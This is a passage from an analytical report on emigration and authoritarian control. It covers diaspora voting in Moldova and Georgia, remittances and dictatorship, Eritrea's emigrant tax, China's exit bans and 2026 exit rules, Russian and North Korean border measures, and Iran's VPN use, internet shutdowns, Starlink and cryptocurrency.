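| Parliament, 2014 | 73,300 | 4.4% | 43.4% | 62.6% |
| Presidential run-off, 2016 | 138,700 | 8.6% | 43.9% | 85.9% |
| Presidential run-off, 2020 | 263,200 | 15.9% | 50.3% | 92.6% |
| Parliament, 2021 | 212,400 | 14.3% | 51.1% | 88.1% |
| EU referendum, October 2024 | 237,600 | 15.5% | 44.0% | 76.1% |
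| Presidential run-off, November 2024 | 329,900 | 19.4% | 48.0% | 82.4% |
| Parliament, 2025 | 281,200 | 17.5% | 52.2% | 79.8% |

Emigrants' votes decided Moldova's referendum and presidential election in 2024. The referendum asked whether to add the goal of joining the European Union to the constitution. "No" led by 115,605 votes at home, but "yes" led by 126,169 abroad and won by 10,564 overall. Two weeks later, the pro-European president, Maia Sandu, trailed Alexandr Stoianoglo by 36,126 votes at home but beat him by 215,835 abroad. ABC News' *Moldova's diaspora tipped the scales in a pivotal election* reports that her opponents called a victory so dependent on people living elsewhere hardly legitimate.

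In September 2025 Sandu's Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS) kept its majority in parliament. It won 43.2% of the vote inside Moldova and would probably have needed a coalition partner without the emigrants' votes.

Where emigrants lived mattered as much in 2024 as it had in 2009. In the 2024 run-off, Sandu won 84% of the emigrant vote in the European Union and 5.5% in Russia. People who prefer Europe may be more likely to move there, and those who work there gain from closer ties between Moldova and Europe, so the gap need not mean that emigrants absorbed the politics of their new countries.

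Emigrants don't have to live under the government they help elect and may know Moldova mostly from social media, which is a serious argument against counting their votes. But many still have children or parents there, and the money emigrants sent home in 2023 was worth 12% of the country's output.

### Attempts to influence or obstruct the vote

ODIHR's *Republic of Moldova, Parliamentary Elections, 28 September 2025* (2026) is the final report of European election observers. It describes a competitive election that gave voters a clear choice, but also extensive vote buying, disinformation and cyberattacks that the Moldovan authorities traced to Russia. The observers also criticised the authorities for disqualifying two parties in the last days before the vote, which left the parties little chance to appeal.

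Anonymous callers and emailers tried to disrupt voting abroad. UATV's *Sandu retains the presidency with a significant lead* reports that threats targeted four polling stations outside Moldova during the 2024 run-off. Radio Moldova reported that bomb threats affected polling stations in six foreign cities in 2025, and that voting in Brussels stopped for a time. PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, judges in *Pro-Western PAS will Retain Independent Power after Parliamentary Elections in Moldova* that Russian services were probably responsible.

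Moldova's authorities made it harder to vote in Russia. They opened 17 polling stations there in 2021 but only two in 2024 and again in 2025, both in Moscow, saying they could not guarantee security elsewhere. Moldovan law allows each station 5,000 ballot papers, and in the 2024 run-off both stations used them all. Promo-LEX, a Moldovan observer group, calculated that past turnout justified ten stations, though it accepted the security argument in 2024. Lyubarev, who lives in Russia, calls the cut discriminatory.

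The cut almost certainly did not change who won the presidency or the 2025 election, because both margins were much larger than the number of extra votes that could have come from Russia. Lyubarev thinks it could have changed the referendum result. About 13,000 more voters in Russia would have reversed that result if they had opposed the change by nine to one, as voters in Moscow did. But that would have brought the total number of voters in Russia to almost 21,000, about 50% more than the record of 14,068, so a different result was possible but unlikely.

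Advance registrations don't reliably show how many people in Russia wanted to vote. In 2025 about 13,000 of the 16,145 requests to vote in person abroad came from Russia, but only 4,205 people voted there. Some people ODIHR interviewed suspected that supporters of more polling stations had inflated the number of requests. Others, including the election commission, worried that someone had misused personal data collected through apps linked to vote buying.

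A government can also stop its emigrants from voting abroad. Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, won 53.9% of the vote in the last general election but only 13.5% abroad, according to International IDEA's *Georgia* (2025). Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Georgia bans overseas voting in move likely to tighten ruling party's grip* (2025) reports that parliament abolished polling stations abroad in December 2025, and that one of the law's authors said emigrants could still vote by coming home. The speaker of parliament said foreign governments could too easily influence voters in the United States and the European Union, and the law's sponsors cited Moldova as a warning. Only 34,574 of roughly 1.5 million Georgians abroad had voted in the last general election, so the ban removed a possible future threat more than a present one.

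### Does money from abroad help the opposition or the ruler?

Remittances reach families even in countries where emigrants cannot vote. Researchers disagree about whether they weaken dictatorships.

Escribà-Folch, Meseguer and Wright (2018), in *Remittances and Protest in Dictatorships*, find that remittances encourage opposition. Using an index that combines several imperfect measures of anti-government protest across countries, they found more protest in autocracies that received more remittances. They also used surveys from eight non-democratic African countries. In areas that favoured the opposition, but not in pro-government areas, people who received money from abroad were more likely to protest than those who did not. This suggests that remittances help existing opponents act on their views but create few new opponents.

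Money from abroad can also make voters less dependent on a ruling party. If a family lives on $600 a year and $200 of that comes from a party boss who expects its votes, it can hardly afford to lose his money. If a daughter in Spain then sends $1,000, the boss's share falls from a third of the family's income to an eighth, and the family can risk voting against him. In Democracy Paradox's *Joseph Wright and Abel Escribà-Folch on Migration's Potential to Topple Dictatorships* (2022), Wright argues that foreign money strengthens whoever controls it. Remittances mostly go straight to families, so they should strengthen citizens.

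The political scientist Faisal Ahmed thinks rulers can benefit even from money that emigrants send directly to their families. Suppose a government has a budget of 100 and spends 60 on schools and clinics and 40 on soldiers and loyal officials. Emigrants then start paying 20 for their relatives' private schooling and medical care. The government can cut public services to 40 without making the average family worse off, and spend the 20 it saves on its supporters.

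Ahmed (2012), in *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income*, studied 97 countries between 1975 and 2004, estimating how likely a government was to lose office at each point in its rule. He counted remittances and foreign aid together. In the more autocratic countries, more of this income was associated with fewer changes of government, regime collapses and outbreaks of serious discontent.

Bad government can cause emigration, which produces remittances, so if remittances and bad government are correlated, bad government may be the cause rather than the effect. In *Remittances Deteriorate Governance*, Ahmed addresses this by looking at poor Muslim countries that produce no oil. When oil prices rise, their emigrants in the Gulf send home more money, regardless of how their governments at home behave. An increase of one standard deviation in remittances raised corruption by 1.5 points on a six-point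 scale. A $600 fall in income per head would have gone with a similar increase in corruption. Ahmed also found signs that governments provided less health care and schooling.

That is a large effect, but oil booms also let Gulf states give more aid to the same governments, which may cause some of the corruption. The 2012 results have a similar weakness because they combine aid, which rulers receive directly, with money that goes to families.

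Both sides could still be right, because they measure different things. Protest can become more common in opposition areas while the government uses what it saves on services to buy loyalty elsewhere, and such a regime might survive for years. Remittances probably weaken a ruler who depends on handouts to win elections more than one who relies mainly on the army. The country the money comes from may also matter, because an emigrant in Saudi Arabia can pay for his sister's schooling but is less likely than one in Sweden to tell her about fair elections.

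### Students who return

Some emigrants bring ideas back in person. The economist Antonio Spilimbergo (2009) looked at students who had gone abroad since the 1950s and found that their home countries tended to become more democratic if the students had gone to democracies. Sending more students abroad made no difference by itself.

Returning graduates often become ministers, officials or professors, so a few thousand of them might influence a government more than many villagers could. But a government planning to liberalise may also be more willing to send students to democracies, and Barsbai and colleagues point out that comparisons between countries cannot show how the influence works. It also does not work on everyone, since Bashar al-Assad trained as an eye doctor in London before he inherited the Syrian dictatorship.

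### Eritrea's tax on its emigrants

Decades of emigration to the West have done little for democracy in Cuba or Iran. In Eritrea, the state raises money from its emigrants. Isaias Afwerki has led the country since independence in 1993 and has never held a national election. Well over half a million Eritreans live abroad, compared with perhaps 3.5 million at home. Many left to escape national service, which often lasts for years despite a legal limit of 18 months.

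Eritrea charges citizens abroad 2% of their income. Embassies can refuse to renew passports or certify documents for people who have not paid, and emigrants may need proof of payment to buy or inherit property at home. Some who fled national service must also sign a statement of regret. In 2011 the UN Security Council ordered Eritrea to stop using extortion and threats to collect the tax, and in 2013 Canada expelled an Eritrean consul over the tax.

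In Clark and colleagues' game, the state gives in to a believable threat to leave only if L, the value of a citizen who stays, is greater than 1. If emigrants later bring the state an income of t, L must be greater than 1 + t. With L at 3, as in the earlier example, the state prefers to lose the citizen once t exceeds 2. A 2% tax alone is unlikely to be worth that much. But emigrants also send foreign currency and support relatives whom the state pays very little for national service, which makes it easier for the government to keep those relatives serving.

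Eritreans abroad have few of the opportunities that Moldovans had to change politics at home. Eritrea's government closed the independent newspapers in 2001, and few people there have internet access. Emigrants can tell their relatives about fair elections, but Eritrea holds none. The emigrants are also divided. Many who left during the war for independence from Ethiopia remain loyal to the party that won the war, while many later refugees want that party out of power. In 2023 supporters and opponents of the government fought in the streets of Stockholm and Tel Aviv, and scores of people were hurt.

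## China's border controls: passports, exit bans and digital tracking

China uses passports mainly to control who may leave, whereas Eritrea's embassies can refuse to renew an emigrant's passport over unpaid tax. China has no general exit visa, and mainland residents made about 290 million border crossings in 2024, including those to and from Hong Kong. But it stops selected people and a few whole groups from leaving. V-Dem, a research project in which experts rate political institutions around the world, finds that 79% of autocracies restrict leaving to at least some extent.

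To stop people from leaving, officials first have to establish who each traveller is, because a ban on one name does not stop someone travelling under another. They also need a list of people to stop, and a guard or machine to check every traveller against it at every airport, port and road out. If they know who intends to go, they can act before that person reaches the border. They need some hold over people abroad as well, since anyone on a permitted trip can decide not to come back. The Stasi attempted all this with paper files and informers, and China now does much of it with databases.

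### Who gets a passport

Since 2002 most Chinese have been able to get a passport by showing an identity card, without the political examination that officials used to require. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that the government never extended this procedure to Xinjiang, Tibet or 13 Tibetan and Hui prefectures in nearby provinces, where applicants may wait years or be refused without a valid reason. In 2016, during a crackdown on Uyghurs, Xinjiang's authorities confiscated the passports they had already issued. They have since let some Uyghurs make short visits abroad.

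State employees often have to hand in their passports and ask for them back before each trip. This practice began with senior officials and has spread to staff at schools, universities and hospitals. In November 2025, the National Immigration Administration let people in 50 cities renew passports entirely online but excluded soldiers and registered state functionaries, according to its *Announcement on Implementing 10 New Measures to Support the Expansion of Opening-up*.

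People from dozens of other places now need extra papers, such as bank statements and employment contracts, and sometimes the approval of several police and party offices. Officials tell them that their home town is "sensitive" because residents have gone abroad to run online frauds. In some places the only apparent reason is that neighbours emigrated illegally. In East Germany and Nazi Germany, emigrants helped people they knew to follow them, so restricting a whole town may be effective at stopping this kind of emigration, though it punishes people who have done nothing wrong.

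Officials can also stop people from leaving by refusing them passports, without having to issue exit bans. Song (2022) notes in *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* that the Chinese term for disapproving an exit often refers to denying someone a passport to keep them from leaving. Counts of exit bans therefore miss many people who cannot leave.

The government has used the same method on almost everyone. In August 2021 the National Immigration Administration announced that it would issue no passports for non-essential travel during the pandemic (*Press Conference on Suspending Issuance of Ordinary Passports and Other Exit-Entry Documents*, 2021). In the first half of that year it had issued about 2% as many passports as in the first half of 2019. It still made exceptions for study, work and business.

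### Who is on the list

An exit ban is an order that stops a named person from leaving the country. The Chongqing government's *Prohibited Exit Situations* (2026) lists ordinary grounds for one, including an unfinished criminal sentence, an unsettled civil case and unpaid wages. Many democracies also stop criminal suspects from leaving. But by 2023 China had 15 laws that allowed exit bans, five of them new or amended since 2018, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China steps up use of exit bans under Xi Jinping* (2023).

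Much of the growth in exit bans involves debt. According to a Chinese judicial report cited by the Taipei Times (2023), courts barred 34,000 people from leaving the country between 2016 and 2018 because of debts, 55% more than in the previous three years. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) cites Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group in Spain, which found about 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in 2025, ten times as many as five years earlier.

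Even 136,000 is only about one for every 10,000 people in China. The figure is a poor measure of political repression, because it includes debtors and leaves out bans that officials impose without going to court. China does not publish a total number of exit bans.

In political cases, officials use exit bans on people who have served their sentences and on family members. The human rights lawyer Yu Wensheng finished a three-year sentence in April 2026. In June the authorities stopped him, his wife and their son from leaving China, saying they threatened national security. Amnesty International's *EU action needed to end China’s exit bans targeting human rights defenders* (2026) also reports that the wife of Gao Zhen, a detained artist, cannot leave the country. Their seven-year-old son, a foreign national, has therefore been unable to return to his school abroad.

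East Germany and Cuba often preferred to have critics leave. But critics abroad can speak freely, and China may think that exile silences them less effectively now that they can reach an audience at home online. Keeping critics in the country also separates them from supporters abroad. Index on Censorship's *How governments are weaponising travel bans to silence dissent* (2026) finds that governments in several countries impose travel bans around protests and elections.

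### Checks at the border and warnings before it

Chinese law requires people to leave through official crossings and submit to inspection there, and it provides for a database that the agencies involved can share. The *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China*, as published by China Daily, allows the police and foreign ministries to make rules for collecting fingerprints and other biometric data at the border. Chinese passports have carried fingerprints on a chip since 2012. Automated gates can check a traveller's name against the list of exit bans and compare the traveller's face or fingerprint with the passport, which makes it hard to use someone else's.

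Officials get an earlier warning from ticket bookings, because passengers must identify themselves to fly or take a long-distance train. A booking shows who plans to travel, where and when, and the state can refuse it. By the end of 2018, the state had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 5.5 million to buy high-speed rail tickets by people on a blacklist, most of whom had ignored court judgments. Many of these tickets were for domestic journeys, but someone who cannot board a train will also find it harder to reach the border.

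A leak in May 2026 exposed a platform developed for police in Zhangjiakou, near Beijing, to track foreigners, and gave some idea of how closely local police can follow individuals. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reports that the site appeared to be a demonstration version but held data on real people. The journalist Sophia Yan found her passport number in it, along with 78 sightings of her at a single intersection.

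The clearest case of officials using such a system to stop a protest came from Henan province in 2022. That April, several rural banks froze their customers' savings. In June, depositors tried to go to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. The health codes on their phones turned red, which was supposed to mean they might have Covid. A red code kept people off trains and out of most public buildings, and could put them in quarantine. Some of these depositors had never left their home provinces and had only scanned a Zhengzhou code that another depositor sent them.

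Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities later found that officials had turned the health codes of 1,317 depositors red, and punished five officials. The public had accepted the codes for disease control, but a few people were able to turn them to another use within days. The red codes delayed the depositors but did not end their protests, and the misuse brought them a good deal of public sympathy. On 10 July about a thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where men in plain clothes beat some of them. The next day regulators promised to start repaying customers with smaller deposits.

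### The rules of September 2026

On 31 July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a 19-article regulation on exit and entry, which took effect on 15 September. The table uses the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

| Ground for stopping a citizen | Who decides | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Police detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
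| Illegal or criminal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A central government department, or the person's home province after an embassy or similar body has checked the facts | Six months to three years after returning |
| Breaking rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central department | No limit given |
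| False papers or statements in an application | Immigration or visa authorities | Refusal of the document or the trip, with no fixed ban |

The authority that imposes an exit ban must tell the person in writing why, on what legal basis, and how to challenge it, unless doing so might affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". Political and technology cases are most likely to fall under that exception, so the people with most reason to object may learn of the ban only at the airport.

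Anyone who does get notice of an exit ban can use China's general procedure for challenging official decisions. If a central ministry imposed the ban, the first appeal goes to that same ministry. The person can then go to court or ask the State Council for a final ruling, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and seldom overrule it on security.

The second ground has the greatest effect on people living abroad. HRIC points out that officials can decide a person has harmed national security without anyone bringing a charge or hearing a defence, and it asks whether attending a rally or giving an interview abroad would count. A student in Toronto who wants to visit her parents in China and then return to finish her degree cannot know the answer, so she may keep quiet or not visit.

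The government says ordinary travellers have nothing to fear. The Cyberspace Administration, which monitors online discussion, wrote that the rules were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The state-run Global Times called them a refinement of existing regulations. Much of the text covers other matters, such as warnings about dangerous destinations and the registration of visa agents.

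Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, largely support this reading in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*. They find no new general requirement for permission to leave, and say officials may not stop someone from leaving merely because of their job or employer. They also note that the law already allowed central departments to stop anyone whose departure might endanger national security or interests. The government therefore gained less new power than feared.

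The rules add technology as an explicit ground for stopping people from leaving and give the decision to the ministry that also enforces export controls. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the grounds are vague and that outsiders will learn what they mean only from actual cases, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports. A Taiwanese official quoted in The Express Tribune's *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* (2026) said the rules legalise practices that had no legal basis. In *China* (2026), Human Rights Watch says the rules violate the right to leave. The government's assurance about ordinary tourists is probably true for now, but it is only an online post, while the power it describes is in a regulation.

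The rules may affect many people who never receive a ban. Song and Guan advise technology firms to review what key employees know before they travel, keep written records, and look closely at anyone leaving for a foreign competitor. Soviet factory managers had to sign a letter before a worker could emigrate. Chinese managers have no such formal duty, but cautious firms may end up vetting employees in much the same way. The authorities had already stopped some senior AI engineers from travelling before the rules took effect.

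### Reaching people who have already left

China can pressure people abroad through their relatives at home. Safeguard Defenders describes officials stopping family members from leaving the country to make someone overseas come back, a practice known as "persuade to return". This is a form of transnational repression, in which a state uses threats, surveillance or violence against its emigrants.

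*Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan 2026) gives Freedom House's latest counts of physical incidents in which governments tried to silence critics abroad: 126 in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014. At least 54 governments, more than a quarter of the world's total, have done this, China most often. These figures are minimums because they cover only known cases and exclude online threats and pressure on relatives.

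Detentions and unlawful deportations made up 97 of the 126 incidents. Most of the recorded repression therefore depended on the host country's officials, whom the emigrant's own government had to persuade, pay or deceive. In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for more than a decade, although other countries had offered to take them. A Thai minister said the deportation had spared Thailand retaliation from China.

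At least 11 incidents involved notices from Interpol, the organisation through which police forces share information. Interpol has 45 people to review more than 10,000 requests a year for red notices, its best-known alert. It generally presumes that a member state's accusation is reasonable. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Interpol added checks on Russian requests but still approved 90% of them.

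### Russia's register and North Korea's fence

Russia also uses a database to stop particular people from leaving, but only after it has called them up. Until 2023 an official generally had to hand a man his draft papers and get a signature, so many men avoided service by not answering the door. Under a law passed that April, a summons counts as delivered seven days after officials post it in an electronic register, even if the man has not read it. He then cannot leave the country until he reports to the recruitment office. If he fails to appear within 20 days of the date on the summons, he can also lose the right to drive, borrow money or sell a home.

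If the register had been working during the exodus of September 2022, the state could have summoned a great many men at once without having to find them at home. It still cannot stop someone who leaves before being summoned, so the register gives nervous men a reason to go early. The border with Belarus is another weak point because it has no routine passport control for Russians.

North Korea has relied far more than China on physical barriers. In January 2020 it closed its borders to keep out Covid, and that August it ordered guards to shoot anyone who entered a zone along the Chinese frontier without permission. Satellite images show that by 2023 it had built nearly 500 kilometres of new fence and thousands of guard posts. Before the closure, smugglers could often bribe guards. The new posts were set close together, which made bribery more dangerous for both smugglers and guards.

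| Year | North Koreans arriving in South Korea |
|---|---|
| 2009 (the peak) | 2,914 |
| 2019 | 1,047 |
| 2020 | 229 |
| 2021 | 63 |
| 2022 | 67 |
| 2023 | 196 |
| 2024 | 236 |

Arrivals of North Koreans in South Korea fell by 94% between 2019 and 2021. The border fence does not fully explain the drop, because most escapees also have to cross China and then Southeast Asia to reach South Korea. People without Chinese papers cannot buy train tickets in China, and pandemic checkpoints made the journey harder. Many who arrived in 2023 and 2024 had left North Korea years earlier. The drop probably reflects both China's digital controls, which kept people who had already left North Korea from reaching safety, and North Korean guards, who stopped others from leaving.

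North Korea's border closure cut its recorded trade with China, by far its largest partner, from about $2.8 billion in 2019 to $318 million in 2021. Few governments would accept a loss of almost 90%, which is a large part of why other rulers prefer to stop selected people from leaving.

### What AI adds, and what still leaks

The Chinese and Russian systems depend mostly on ordinary databases, which can store lists of names and block ticket purchases without AI. AI makes it easier to recognise faces in crowds, match records that spell a name differently, and search messages and bookings for signs that someone plans to emigrate. The 2026 rules let border officials demand electronic data from travellers, and software could sort through far more of it than people could.

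Predicting who will stay abroad is harder than recognising people, because few travellers intend to stay away. Suppose there are 100 million departures a year, 50,000 of them by travellers who plan not to return. A model that flags 80% of those travellers and 1% of everyone else would flag 40,000 correctly and about a million wrongly. Banning everyone it flagged would badly disrupt business and tourism, but interviewing each of them for ten minutes would take only about 100 full-time officers. AI prediction is therefore much more useful for deciding whom to question than whom to ban.

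Replacing guards with automated gates also leaves fewer people for smugglers to bribe. The officials who maintain the list can still take bribes, however, and each has more power than a guard who controls one stretch of river. The Henan case showed how much harm a few people with access can do, even when they are acting for the state.

Some people under exit bans still get out. In 2023 the Chinese lawyer Lu Siwei, whom officials had stopped at Shanghai airport two years earlier, crossed by land into Laos. Laotian police arrested him on his way to Thailand and sent him back, and a Chinese court later jailed him. In the summer of 2023 the activist Kwon Pyong, also under an exit ban, rode a jet ski about 300 kilometres to South Korea. China fenced long stretches of its southern border during the pandemic, but its whole land border is about 22,000 kilometres long. Since April 2026 it has also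 issued electronic permits for restricted border areas, according to the National Immigration Administration's *Announcement on the Implementation of Electronic Border Administration Area Permit* (2026).

China loses far more people through permitted trips. In the year to September 2023, American border officers stopped about 24,000 Chinese citizens who had crossed from Mexico without permission. Most had left China legally, often as tourists. A government can reduce such losses only by restricting travel, which also stops people who would have come home, or by threatening the relatives of those who stay abroad.

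Selective exit bans avoid most of the harm of closing the border to everyone, and could still deprive people of much of the leverage that exit gives them. If the state can identify the citizens it needs and ban only them from leaving, it no longer has to make concessions to them, and everyone else can still travel. The Soviet Union tried this with security clearances, but officials had to examine each applicant. China can do it with far less disruption.

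A weakness of this approach is that people who expect to become valuable enough for the state to hold back have a reason to leave before that happens. Signs of this were already visible in the summer of 2026. The State Council published its rules 46 days before they took effect. A Beijing resident said her colleagues were discussing whether to get new passports before then, and an immigration agency in the city reported a surge of enquiries about New Zealand.

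## Iran: VPNs, encrypted messages and cryptocurrency as substitutes for leaving

Someone barred from leaving a country may still be able to read banned news, send messages the police cannot read, or save in a currency the government does not issue. This is virtual exit, which means escaping a state's control of information or money by technical means without leaving its territory. The most common tool is a VPN (virtual private network), an encrypted connection to a server abroad through which users can open sites their government blocks.

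Virtual exit matters most to people who want to leave and can't. In *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War*, Maleki (2026) found that 43% of Iranians wanted to emigrate if the situation in their country stayed the same. Most of them, 32% of the total, wanted to go legally but lacked the means. The survey recruited respondents through VPN services, so it may overstate discontent even after weighting.

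### Why a VPN gives little leverage

An emigrant takes her work and taxes with her, while someone who installs a VPN still goes to work the next morning. Clark and colleagues' game can show what difference this makes. Suppose a citizen whose complaint fails turns to virtual exit, and that this costs the state d in lost control. If the state ignores the complaint, it gets 1 + L − d. If it gives in, she has no need of the tools and it gets L. It therefore gives in only if

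L > 1 + L − d, which means d > 1

L, the value of a citizen who stays, no longer affects whether the state gives in, so a surgeon whom the state badly needs gains no more leverage from a VPN than anyone else does. With L at 3 and d at 0.4, the state gets 3.6 by ignoring her and 3 by giving in. If she could emigrate instead, the state would get only 1 by ignoring her. Virtual exit may help a ruler keep such people by making life at home bearable enough that they stop trying to leave.

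So everything depends on d, which will be large only if uncensored information leads to protest or if private money drains the state's finances.

### How Iranians get around the filters

Iran's international internet traffic passes through state-controlled gateways and companies. Even in ordinary times, filters block Instagram, YouTube and many other sites. The state outlawed unlicensed VPNs in February 2024, according to TechRadar's *Nearly 90% of Iranians now use a VPN to bypass internet censorship*, but most internet users ignore the ban. Iran International's *81% of Iranian internet users bypass censorship with VPNs* (2025) reports that parliament's research centre found that 81% of internet users used VPNs in December 2024.

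Filterwatch's *A Fraying Connection* (2026) compares two later polls, which put the share using VPNs or similar tools at 78.6% in June 2025 and 74.4% in June 2026. The fall may not be real, because the first poll was by telephone, while in the second, interviewers working for the communications ministry asked people face to face about something illegal. Some users may also have stopped because free tools now work less well. By 2026 about 12% of users were paying more than 500,000 tomans a month (about $2.65) to get around the filters.

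Some of the money spent on VPNs may go to the regime's friends. The Stimson Center's *The VPN Epidemic in Iran* cites critics who say that the people pushing for stricter filtering often sell VPNs themselves. Estimates of the market's size differ too much to tell how much these sellers earn.

Much VPN use has little to do with politics. A digital rights activist told DW that women in small towns sold dried fruit and handmade clothes online (*Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain*, 2026).

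Encrypted messaging apps hide what people write from the company that carries the message, but the state can still block the app. Several people told DW in May 2026 that WhatsApp did not work even through a VPN. Encryption also does not protect someone whose phone the police have unlocked. In July the intelligence ministry published a list of "hostile" media outlets and online personalities, and anyone who sends them a video can now face five to ten years in prison.

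### The shutdowns of 2026

A VPN needs a working connection, and in 2026 the Iranian state twice cut nearly all connections to the outside world. Anti-government protests began on 28 December 2025 and grew sharply on 8 January, when the first shutdown started. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran’s 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes how the authorities also disabled mobile phones, landlines and the domestic network they had spent more than a decade building. Security forces killed thousands of people. Most connections returned from 27 January, but in mid-February traffic was still about 40% below its earlier level.

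The second shutdown began on 28 February, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted 88 days. Traffic fell to well under 1% of its previous level, according to Cloudflare (2026), a company that handles web traffic for sites worldwide. Iran's main internet addresses remained visible from abroad throughout, which suggests that the state filtered traffic rather than disconnecting its networks. Filtering allowed it to let chosen people through.

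Some officials and other people the state trusted had "white SIM cards", which are exempt from filtering. During the second shutdown the state also sold a service called Internet Pro to approved businesses and academics. Like China's selective exit bans, this was an attempt to control people without doing too much damage to the economy. But a spokesman for Iran's guilds pointed out, in RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*, that a shop with internet access still cannot sell online to customers who have none.

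Estimates of the damage vary widely. The totals below multiply each daily figure by 88.

| Who made the estimate | Loss per day | Loss over 88 days |
|---|---|---|
| Official of an IT trade guild, all losses | $10–15 million | $0.9–1.3 billion |
| Communications minister, including side effects | $32–38 million | $2.8–3.3 billion |
| Chamber of Commerce official, direct losses | $30–40 million | $2.6–3.5 billion |
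| Same official, with indirect losses | $70–80 million | $6.2–7.0 billion |

The lowest figure comes from Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*. The minister gave his figure in tomans, and ASL19, a group that works against internet censorship, converted it at two exchange rates in *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). ASL19 also estimated losses of about $40 million a day by assuming that the shutdown wiped out the whole digital economy, or 4% of national output. That is probably too high for direct losses, since many domestic services kept running. Together, the estimates put the cost of the second shutdown at between 0.2% and 1.9% of a year's output.

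Even the highest of these did not make the state reconnect quickly. The shutdown outlasted the 39-day war by about seven weeks. In May President Masoud Pezeshkian set up a committee that voted nine to two to restore access. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) recounts how four opponents, including a member of the council that oversees internet policy, went to court to stop the committee. One of the president's deputies responded by publishing a poll in which only 8.2% of respondents wanted to keep the restrictions. The business losses and public anger did give one faction arguments against another. But traffic later settled at about 59% of its level before the shutdowns, according to IT Brief New Zealand, and the blocks on foreign platforms remained.

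### Satellite terminals

Terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, bypass Iran's internet gateways. In January, volunteers shared terminals with thousands of people, although Iran had passed a law in 2025 that punishes personal use with six months to two years in prison. Iran International's *Tehran set to implement law expanding death penalty to online offenses* reports that the law allows the death penalty only for people whom a court considers enemy agents acting against the state or spying, though some headlines suggested that any user could face it.

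TRT Haber's *İran polisi* reports that police said in August 2026 they had seized 997 terminals and detained 163 people in four months. Iran also interfered with the signal during the January protests. An official later called the operation a complete success, but activists said they had still managed to use some terminals.

In September a deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink became widespread, the state would have to cut off the country's electricity in a crisis because it could no longer cut off the internet. Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, interprets this mainly as an attempt to discourage buyers, since a power cut would also stop hospitals, banks and the state's own offices. Terminals with batteries might stay online anyway. In the game, virtual exit through satellite internet would hurt the state no more on a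 normal day than virtual exit through a good VPN. But when protests start, the state could no longer end virtual exit by shutting down the internet, which is its least damaging way of doing so.

### Savings in cryptocurrency

Iranians have a strong reason to get their savings out of the national currency. A dollar cost about 156,000 tomans on the free market in January 2026, and Digital Impact Lab's conversions imply a rate of about 264,000 by the autumn. Over that period, the value of 156 million tomans in savings would have fallen from about $1,000 to about $590.

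Most Iranians can't easily move money abroad by the routes Chinese savers used in 2015, because sanctions cut Iran's banks off from foreign ones. Cryptocurrency is easier to get. A saver sends tomans to an Iranian exchange and buys Bitcoin or a stablecoin (a token whose issuer promises to keep it worth one dollar). She can then move it to a wallet that only she can open. Buying cryptocurrency can hurt a ruler more than using a VPN does, because a government that prints money to pay its bills is in effect taxing everyone who holds the currency. People who switch to something else escape the tax and weaken the currency further.

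But the buyer has to use an exchange, which the state can regulate. In September 2025 Iran's central bank limited each person to buying $5,000 of stablecoins a year and holding no more than $10,000. The exchanges are also a target for Iran's enemies. In June 2025 hackers widely linked to Israel took about $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest exchange, and destroyed it by sending it to addresses from which nobody can recover it.

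The state also uses cryptocurrency to evade sanctions. The tracing firm Chainalysis estimated that addresses linked to the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, received about half the value flowing into Iranian cryptocurrency services in the last quarter of 2025. Another tracing firm, Elliptic, found that the central bank had bought at least $507 million of the stablecoin Tether. Tether's issuer has frozen some tokens linked to Iran, so ordinary savers also risk having theirs frozen.

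EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity fell to about a fifth of its normal level when the second shutdown began, but recovered to more than three-quarters by the end of the shutdown. Since internet traffic was below 1% of normal for most of that time, people and institutions with privileged access may have accounted for much of the recovery. The data cannot show whether ordinary families could reach their savings.

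### Does uncensored information change politics?

The best experiment on this comes from China. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to a tool for getting past the censors and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and the rest spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

Chen and Yang also temporarily rewarded some students for correctly answering quizzes about what foreign newspapers had reported. These students kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped. They became better informed and more critical of the government, and more of them planned to leave China. In this case virtual exit encouraged real exit, contrary to the suggestion that it might make people content to stay. The students told their roommates little of what they had learned, so Chen and Yang concluded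 that China's censorship could survive even if many more people got access.

However, censors can accidentally increase demand for VPNs. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), the political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied what happened when China blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of September 2014. Many users downloaded VPNs to regain access. With the VPNs, they also joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked years before, and read Wikipedia pages on forbidden political subjects.

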